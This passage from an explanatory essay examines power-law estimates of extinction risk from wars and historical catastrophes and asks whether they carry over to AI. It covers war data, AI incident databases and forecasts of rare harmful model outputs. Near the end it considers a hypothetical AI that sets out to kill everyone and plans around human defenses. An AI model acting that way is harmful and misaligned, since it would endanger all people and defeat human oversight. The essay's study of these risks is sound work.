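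Grilo reported that 102 of the distributions had an R² of at least 99.7 percent, and that their annual extinction probabilities ranged from 0 to 15.7 percent. The 15.7 percent appears to be a mistake, because the method multiplies by the 10 percent chance that a year falls in the tail, so no result can exceed 10 percent. Grilo also gives a maximum of 2.95 percent elsewhere. Grilo preferred the median estimate from the 100 best-fitting distributions, which was 6.36 × 10⁻¹⁴ a year, or about once in 16 trillion years.

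Clauset, who commented on a draft, wrote that "these calculations are fun, but they are not science." Clauset objected that a high R² does not identify a good fit to heavy-tailed data. The problem is especially severe here because Grilo's method sorts about 20 years of data (10% of 199) into a histogram of only four or five bars. Many of the distributions have three or more adjustable parameters, so it is unsurprising that nearly all of them matched the bars. Clauset recommended first testing which distributions are statistically plausible, then treating those as an ensemble and refitting each to resampled data. Even then, Clauset doubted that the process producing wars would stay the same for long enough.

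Clare conceded that the original estimate was too high and made too little allowance for other curves, but thought Grilo had overcorrected. Globalization and new technologies such as machine guns and bombs helped make the Second World War so large, and weapons have changed again since. About a third of the record comes from before 1900, when a war on several continents was hardly possible. Annual figures also split a long war into several data points that are not independent. Clare also found a figure of once in 16 trillion years too small to believe in a world with 12,000 nuclear warheads. Grilo answered that the area a nuclear first strike could destroy had fallen by 89 percent since 1962, and that people judge very small probabilities badly.

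In *Can a conflict cause human extinction?*, Grilo (2024) repeated the extrapolation with conflict deaths from 1400 to 2000, including civilians. The median annual extinction probability across the distributions was zero, but 5 percent of them gave a probability of about 5 percent or more. At that rate, humanity would have had almost no chance of surviving those six centuries. Grilo also found that a higher R² did not always mean a better fit, as Clauset had warned.

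Grilo therefore put more weight on power laws fitted only to the deadliest years. Fitting the 32 deadliest gave an annual extinction probability of 9 × 10⁻¹². This is also weak evidence, because the 32 years are not independent events. The highest death rates in the adjusted data come from the first half of the 17th century, largely because of the Thirty Years' War, so a single war may account for many of the points. The adjustment relies on a rough guess by Peter Brecke, who collected the data, that the records cover only 3 to 5 percent of deaths in 1400. Grilo also fitted the power laws by drawing a straight line through the survival curve, and Clauset, Shalizi and Newman had shown that this method gives unreliable error bars.

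### Mean or median

For the 100 best-fitting distributions in Grilo's first analysis, the median annual probability of extinction was 6.36 × 10⁻¹⁴ and the mean was 0.132 percent, about 20 billion times higher. The 33 best-fitting distributions all gave less than 10⁻¹³. The 34th gave 0.0219 percent, and including it raised the mean of the best 34 to 6.45 × 10⁻⁶ but barely changed the median.

Grilo thought it unreasonable for a single curve to change the answer by eight orders of magnitude. The median is less sensitive to outliers, and it has done better than the mean at combining forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus. Grilo also argued that the mean ignores the information in very low estimates. Ryan Greenblatt and others replied that the mean is appropriate when there is not enough data to distinguish between the curves.

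Their argument follows from the rules of probability. If exactly one of the curves is correct, and wᵢ is the probability that it is curve i, then

P(extinction) = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ,

where pᵢ is the extinction probability under curve i. This is a weighted mean. With equal weights on 34 curves, the 34th contributes 0.000219/34, or 6.4 × 10⁻⁶, however small the other probabilities are. To bring the total below 10⁻¹³, an analyst would have to give that curve a weight of less than about 1 in 2 billion.

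Starting from equal weights, this would be justified only if the other curves had a log-likelihood about 18 units higher. Data on nearly 12,000 Californian earthquakes gave a difference of 24 between a power law and a power law with a cut-off. Some 20 years of data on war deaths are very unlikely to give a difference nearly that large. Metaculus's track record doesn't help much either, since no set of resolved questions can test a probability of 10⁻¹³.

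But the mean depends on the weights, and equal weights treat every distribution in a software library as equally plausible, although the programmers did not choose them as theories of war. The median has the same weakness, since adding more distributions with an upper limit pulls it toward zero. Clauset and Woodard declined to average even their few curves for terrorism, because an average can hide uncertainty about the tail and give a falsely precise interval.

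Grilo also offered a way to judge the weights. For the annual extinction risk to be 0.0122 percent, a year of war that kills at least a tenth of humanity must have at least a 14.8 percent chance of killing everyone. Grilo considered this far too high. Clare found it high, "though perhaps not ludicrously high", and acknowledged that the original estimate might be ten times too large. Clauset's power law implies an even higher figure for whole wars, since 30 percent of those that kill at least a tenth of humanity would kill everyone. People can reason about this disagreement by asking how likely a war that has killed 800 million people is to kill the other 7.2 billion.

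### What could bend the curve

No war can kill more people than exist, so a power law without an upper limit must be wrong at some size. How much a limit lowers the estimate depends on the shape of the distribution near that limit. The table shows three ways of applying a limit of 8 billion deaths to Clauset's fit, and the resulting chance that a war kills at least 90 percent of humanity. For simplicity, it treats battle deaths as if they were total deaths.

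| Treatment of the limit | Chance per war |
|---|---|
| Wars that the curve places above 8 billion kill everyone | 3.5 in 10,000 |
| Stretched scale, as in Cirillo and Taleb's work on epidemics | 2.1 in 10,000 |
| Curve stops at 8 billion, and smaller wars take up the remaining probability | 0.2 in 10,000 |

The last treatment gives a result about 18 times lower than the first. The war record provides no basis for choosing between them, because the curves are practically identical up to the size of the Second World War.

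The curve could also bend well below the limit. Claudio Cioffi-Revilla and Manus Midlarsky argued in 2004 that the largest wars are rarer than a power law implies. They suggested that public pressure for peace grows as a war draws in more of the population, and that governments can manage only so many alliances and fronts. Their evidence was that the 13 largest international wars gave a different exponent from the full set. This evidence is weak, because estimates from 13 events vary widely by chance. A power law also usually holds only above a cutoff, so the full set may give a different exponent even if the largest wars follow one.

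Fighting might also stop because too few people were left to continue it. Arden Koehler of the career advice organization 80,000 Hours objected to Clare's estimate because a war would be unlikely to go on after killing 90 percent of humanity. Remote populations would also be hard to wipe out, and Clare had asked how a war would kill every Australian farmer. However, the Paraguayan War of 1864–70 may have killed more than half of Paraguay's population, which suggests that a society can keep fighting through enormous losses, at least when its enemies remain strong, though the estimates are very uncertain. Clare and Rani Martin also argued that nuclear and biological weapons and military AI have removed the technical limits that once kept wars from threatening everyone.

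### How wars grow

Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, used yearly battle deaths from 1946 to 2008 to study whether large wars tend to slow down. For each year of a war, they calculated an escalation factor, the next year's deaths divided by the current year's. Each additional year of war carried about a 10 percent risk that deaths would at least roughly double, and a 1 percent risk that they would rise tenfold or more.

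In civil wars, the factors depended on how intense the fighting already was. Above about 500 deaths a year, fighting tended to decrease the following year. Possible reasons include the limited population of a single country, the difficulty rebels have in raising money and recruits, and exhaustion. By contrast, even the largest wars between states seemed as likely to escalate as to de-escalate.

Clauset, Walter and colleagues then simulated wars by drawing a length and a first-year death toll, and multiplying the toll by a random escalation factor each year. When they included the slowdown at high intensities, the simulations closely reproduced the sizes of civil wars. Without escalation, the simulations produced too few civil wars of intermediate size and no interstate wars as large as the biggest on record.

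The evidence for interstate wars is much thinner, with 97 escalation factors from 18 wars compared with 1,415 from 188 civil wars. There were too few interstate factors to build a separate model, so the simulations used those from civil wars and left out the slowdown. They also started interstate wars at 20 times the civil-war level, and matched the largest wars best when they applied two escalation factors a year instead of one. Other versions of the model could also fit, so the match shows that unchecked escalation is enough to produce wars as large as those on record, but not that escalation would remain unchecked in a war hundreds of times larger.

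The yearly data include interstate wars only from after 1945, so they leave out both world wars. Even in the Second World War, combatant deaths equaled only about 0.8 percent of the world's population. No war on record has been large enough to show whether interstate wars slow down when they begin to exhaust the world's population, as civil wars may do within one country.

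## Using past disasters to estimate the risk from AI

When analysts extend the war curve to extinction, they are still comparing wars with a larger war. To estimate the risk from AI, they also have to argue that a curve based on wars, famines and epidemics applies to AI, which has never killed a large share of humanity. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) rejects that argument, on the grounds that AI catastrophe has no precedents or even close analogies. Others think history is still the best place to start.

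### Base rates since 1500

AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt's *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* combines Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labor. Since 1500, 11 events have each killed at least 1 percent of the world's population within a decade, a rate of about 2 percent a year. Above that level, frequency was roughly inversely proportional to severity. An event that kills at least 10 percent should therefore have about a 0.2 percent chance of occurring each year, or 5 percent over 25 years.

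Inverse proportion means a survival exponent of 1, or α = 2. With 11 events, the exponent's standard error is about 0.3, so the rate for a 10 percent loss could easily be from 0.1 to 0.4 percent a year. Extending the line to extinction, which Steinhardt did not do, gives 0.02 percent a year, with a range from 0.005 to 0.08 percent. The line also fits smaller events poorly. It predicts a rate of 20 percent a year for events that kill at least 0.1 percent of humanity, but the observed rate was 8 percent. Steinhardt suggests that smaller events may be missing from the lists, or that the true curve may be lognormal, in which case the extinction figure is too high.

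Steinhardt starts from base rates because most stories about the future are too specific to be probable, and because successful forecasters usually begin with how often similar events have happened. Steinhardt argues that even if technology has made the present unlike the past, novelty alone can't justify an estimate far above the base rate, because many technologies have appeared and none has caused a catastrophe on this scale. A higher estimate has to be based on features that AI shares with past causes of catastrophe.

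Steinhardt finds several parallels between AI and the causes of past disasters. Epidemics and invasive species spread because they copy themselves and their victims have no defenses against them, and AI systems can also copy themselves and adapt quickly. Wars and overhunting depend on coordinated groups, and developers might train AI systems to coordinate in far larger groups than humans can. AI could also put people out of work and cause political unrest. On this basis, Steinhardt expected AI to raise the chance of a 10 percent population loss over 25 years from 5 percent, the estimate based on the historical record, to 15 percent. Two thirds of that total therefore comes from a judgment about AI.

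The base rate also depends on measuring exposure in calendar years rather than economic growth. World GDP has doubled as many times since 1900 as it did between the year 0 and 1900. If catastrophes kept pace with growth, they would now be much more frequent per decade. Steinhardt saw no sign of this in the data but had not analyzed it in detail.

Other comparisons give very different answers. Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* collects priors for human extinction caused by superhuman AI before 2070, which range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. One comparison uses the arrival of humans, after which about half of all species of very large animals died out. The rate falls to 6 percent if humans are counted as one of eight great apes, since none of the others is known to have caused an extinction, and to 0.1 percent if they are counted as one of 450 primates.

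Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, warn against what Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the belief that nothing can be worse than the worst event so far. They also point out that the distribution of losses may change over time. Their remedy, nearly the opposite of Steinhardt's, is to have writers produce detailed disaster scenarios and insurance underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each. A US terrorism insurance program already asks insurers to make such estimates for an imaginary radioactive car bomb in Atlanta. The method can include causes of disaster that are missing from the historical record, but its probabilities are judgments that can't be checked against that record.

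### Testing a 6 percent estimate against a power law

In an online discussion, Vasco Grilo tested a judgment of this kind against the war data. Another participant had given a 20 percent chance of superintelligent AI within ten years and a 30 percent chance that AI causes extinction. Grilo multiplied these to get a 6 percent chance of extinction within ten years. Killing everyone is ten times as severe as killing a tenth of humanity, and Grilo took 1.60, the average exponent from power laws fitted to battle deaths, as the survival exponent. The chance of losing at least a tenth of humanity would then be

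0.06 / 10^−1.60 = 0.06 / 0.0251 = 2.39,

or 239 percent. Grilo concluded that the 6 percent estimate was inconsistent with the way disasters are usually distributed. The other participant did not question the arithmetic.

But studies of war usually report the density exponent α. Clauset's value of 1.53 for interstate wars means a survival exponent of 0.53. The Second World War also shows that 1.60 is far too high for a survival exponent. Among the 51 wars in Clauset's tail sample, a survival exponent of 1.60 would predict only 0.0002 wars as deadly as the Second World War. An exponent of 0.60 would predict about 0.5, which is compatible with the one that happened. If 1.60 is a density exponent, the calculation becomes

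0.06 / 10^−0.60 = 0.06 / 0.251 = 0.24.

A 24 percent chance is possible, so the contradiction disappears.

The corrected figure is still about 12 times the 2 percent that Steinhardt's base rate gives for ten years. If we extend the same curve to smaller disasters, the 6 percent estimate implies about one AI disaster with at least 80 million deaths within ten years, and nearly four with at least 8 million. These are expected numbers of events, so they can exceed one, but few people expect anything like them. Someone who holds the 6 percent estimate has to accept these predictions or explain why the curve doesn't apply.

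Grilo had also fitted a power law to Metaculus forecasts of small AI catastrophes, which gave a 0.004 percent chance of extinction from an AI malfunction before 2100. The other participant replied that even with 99 percent confidence in this model, the alternatives would mostly determine the overall estimate. A 1 percent weight on the 6 percent estimate adds 0.06 percentage points, which is 15 times the power law's figure.

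### All-or-nothing catastrophes

The participant's main reply was that superintelligent AI will probably kill either everyone or no one, so no single curve connects small AI accidents to extinction. The participant put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills about a tenth of humanity at roughly 1 in 1,000. Combined with the 6 percent chance of extinction, this implies that about 98 percent of AI catastrophes at least that large would kill everyone. Under a power law with a survival exponent of 0.60, only 25 percent would. Reaching 98 percent would take a survival exponent of about 0.007, far below the 0.34 that Corral found for epidemics.

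The physicist Didier Sornette uses the term "dragon kings" for extreme events that come from a different process than smaller events do. A curve fitted to the smaller events gives no information about how often dragon kings occur, however well it fits. A catastrophe caused by an AI that set out to kill everyone could be a dragon king. Wars often slow down as armies run out of soldiers, and epidemics as they run out of people to infect, but such an AI would have a reason to continue until no one was left.

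*The curve of AI death*, a post about prediction markets, defends the opposite view. Its author treats a power law as a strong prior for AI deaths because plagues, wars and financial crises all seem to follow one, though the curve for AI may be "spikier" than usual. The author doubts that thought experiments about superintelligence are strong enough evidence to expect a jump from a few deaths in self-driving cars to the death of everyone. Since nobody could collect on a correct bet on extinction, the author made the question testable by opening markets on smaller AI death tolls.

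This prior is most convincing for AI disasters that work through familiar causes. If a terrorist used AI to design a pathogen, the outbreak would still depend on how the pathogen spread and how people responded, as past epidemics did. The prior is much weaker for an AI that plans around human defenses, because no past disaster involved such an opponent.

A long period without medium-sized AI disasters should lower the estimate of extinction risk if AI harms follow a power law, but it should barely change the estimate if AI catastrophe is all-or-nothing. The all-or-nothing view is therefore hard to test, so an estimate based on it depends heavily on arguments about what advanced AI systems could do and what goals they would have.

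### Perrier's threshold model

A sudden jump in harm need not rule out a heavy-tailed curve. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, describes an AI system with one control parameter, here called c. Below a threshold c*, the system stays in a safe state and causes no damage. Above it, the system jumps to a new state, and damage Y grows with the distance past the threshold:

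Y ∝ (c − c*)^(mp).

Here m describes how far the system jumps and p how quickly harm rises with the size of the jump. In Perrier's main example m is 1/2. The chance of damage greater than y is then

P(Y > y) = P(c > c* + C · y^(1/(mp))),

where C is a constant.

The tail of the damage therefore depends on the tail Perrier assumes for c, and crossing a threshold isn't enough to make it heavy. If c has a power-law tail with survival exponent k, damage has one with survival exponent k/(mp). But if c has an exponential tail and mp = 1, damage has an exponential tail too, and extreme harm is much rarer.

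Perrier's theorem also assumes that damage becomes infinite at the threshold, which conflicts with the formula above, where damage starts at zero and grows. Infinite damage at the threshold would produce a power law even if c had a thin tail. But it would also make barely crossing the threshold worse than crossing it by a wide margin, which is a strange assumption for AI risk.

Perrier calls this a toy model and does not test it on data. Perrier does not specify what c would measure, but suggests computing power, autonomy or the strength of attacks on the system. Perrier's companion paper, *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025), instead uses distributions from older technologies. An analyst might start with data on conventional warehouse machinery, then add a small probability of an extreme failure drawn from a generalized Pareto distribution.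 Experts choose that probability and the heaviness of the tail, so their judgment determines the estimated risk of the worst outcomes until AI data are available.

### What the AI data measure

The most direct approach is to fit a curve to deaths from AI. Freitas-Groff tried this with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures. The database contained at most a few dozen fatal incidents, and more plausibly fewer than ten. Freitas-Groff fitted normal, lognormal and Pareto (power-law) distributions, and none passed a test of fit. For deaths caused directly by AI, the estimated annual chance of 8 billion deaths was zero under the lognormal and 2.3 in 100,000 under the Pareto.

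The Pareto results are inconsistent with each other. A fit to individual incidents gave a chance of about 5 in a billion per incident, which would match the annual figure only if nearly 5,000 such incidents occurred each year. Freitas-Groff attributes discrepancies of this kind to flukes of the fit and considers the exercise uninformative about extinction.

There appears to be no newer fit to deaths from AI, because the larger collections of incidents mostly measure something else. The MIT AI Incident Tracker data in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) cover 1,498 incidents, but they record severity as ordinal ratings. A 4 is worse than a 2 by an unknown factor, so these ratings cannot give an exponent for deaths. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026), 96 percent of incidents with autonomous vehicles had negligible or minor severity,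 and only three counted as "substantial". *RiskNet* (2026) reports a power law with an exponent of about 2.53 across some 54,000 incidents, but it counts news reports per incident, so the exponent describes media coverage rather than harm.

The most detailed comparison of curves uses the severity of language models' wrong answers. In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) asked 21 open-weight models 10,000 questions each and scored their errors from 0.5 (slight imprecision) to 4 (confident fabrication). A stretched exponential fitted best for 13 models, a power law with a cut-off for four, and an exponential for four. Neither a pure power law nor a lognormal fitted best for any model. These results are weak evidence about catastrophes because the scale has only eight levels of error and stops at 4.

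Wang also tested whether errors on easy questions could predict the number of severe errors on hard ones. The predictions were too low for 17 of the 21 models and too high for none. The slope of the curve had hardly changed, but severe errors were more common at every level. An analyst could therefore get the shape of the curve right and still underestimate the risk after conditions change, as they would if AI systems took on harder and more consequential tasks.

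Insurance data come closer to measuring losses. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* examines more than 150 cyber incidents from 2020 to 2024, each with at least two victims. A power law with α = 1.74 passed the goodness-of-fit test (p = 0.52). The lognormal and the power law with a cut-off fitted slightly better, but the differences were not statistically significant. The rest of the analysis used the pure power law because the goal was to estimate the worst case.

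Insurance limits obscure the full cost of an incident, so the study ranked events by the number of insured victims. It then assumed a loss of $2 billion for the largest, the theft of data through the file-transfer software MOVEit. An event 100 times larger, costing about $200 billion, would occur once in 206 years on average. That average comes from 10,000 resampled data sets and has a standard deviation of 621 years. It understates the risk, because averaging waiting times gives the most weight to the data sets in which large events are rarest. Averaging the annual probabilities would give a higher estimate of the risk. The paper also contains a misprint of the kind that matters in Grilo's calculation. It gives the effect of a tenfold increase in size as 10^−1.74, but its result of 0.183 matches 10^−0.74.

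Insurers have little data on losses from AI to which they could fit a distribution. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) finds that incidents per use seem to be falling while the largest losses seem to be rising, and warns that losses "could become heavy-tailed". *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) bases the upper tail of its financial losses on a single case, the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost more than $460 million through faulty automated orders. Even a longer record would be hard to use. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) points out that the failure of a widely used model could hit every business that relies on it at once, so the losses would not be independent.

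### Forecasting rare model outputs

Researchers can check extrapolations of how often a language model produces harmful outputs, because they can generate more data. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured the probability that each of many prompts would draw out a harmful response, such as instructions for making chlorine gas. They took the ten highest probabilities from a test set of 100 to 1,000 prompts, fitted a line to them on a transformed scale and extended it to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. They then ran the larger set and compared the result with the prediction.

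When they extended the line from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts for dangerous chemical and biological information came within a factor of ten of the true value. Across their tests of this kind, the method underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a baseline that fitted a lognormal to the negative logarithms of all the probabilities. The method used only the most dangerous prompts, while the baseline used every prompt. The comparison therefore shows that a curve fitted mostly to ordinary cases can badly underestimate extreme ones, but it is not evidence against lognormal tails in general.

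The success depended on drawing the test prompts and the later prompts from the same source. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when users change their behavior or attackers adapt. They also forecast only how often a model gives harmful answers, not how many deaths would result, and one answer might lead to more deaths than many others combined.

Some failures may be too rare to find even in billions of samples. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes to estimate their probability from the model's internal structure. If a catastrophic output required 20 internal features to be active together, and each was active 1 percent of the time, the estimate would be 10^−40, assuming the features were independent. If they were always active together, the probability would be 1 percent. In the center's experiments, this approach had not yet done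 better than importance sampling, which draws more samples from the inputs most likely to cause failure and then corrects for the oversampling.
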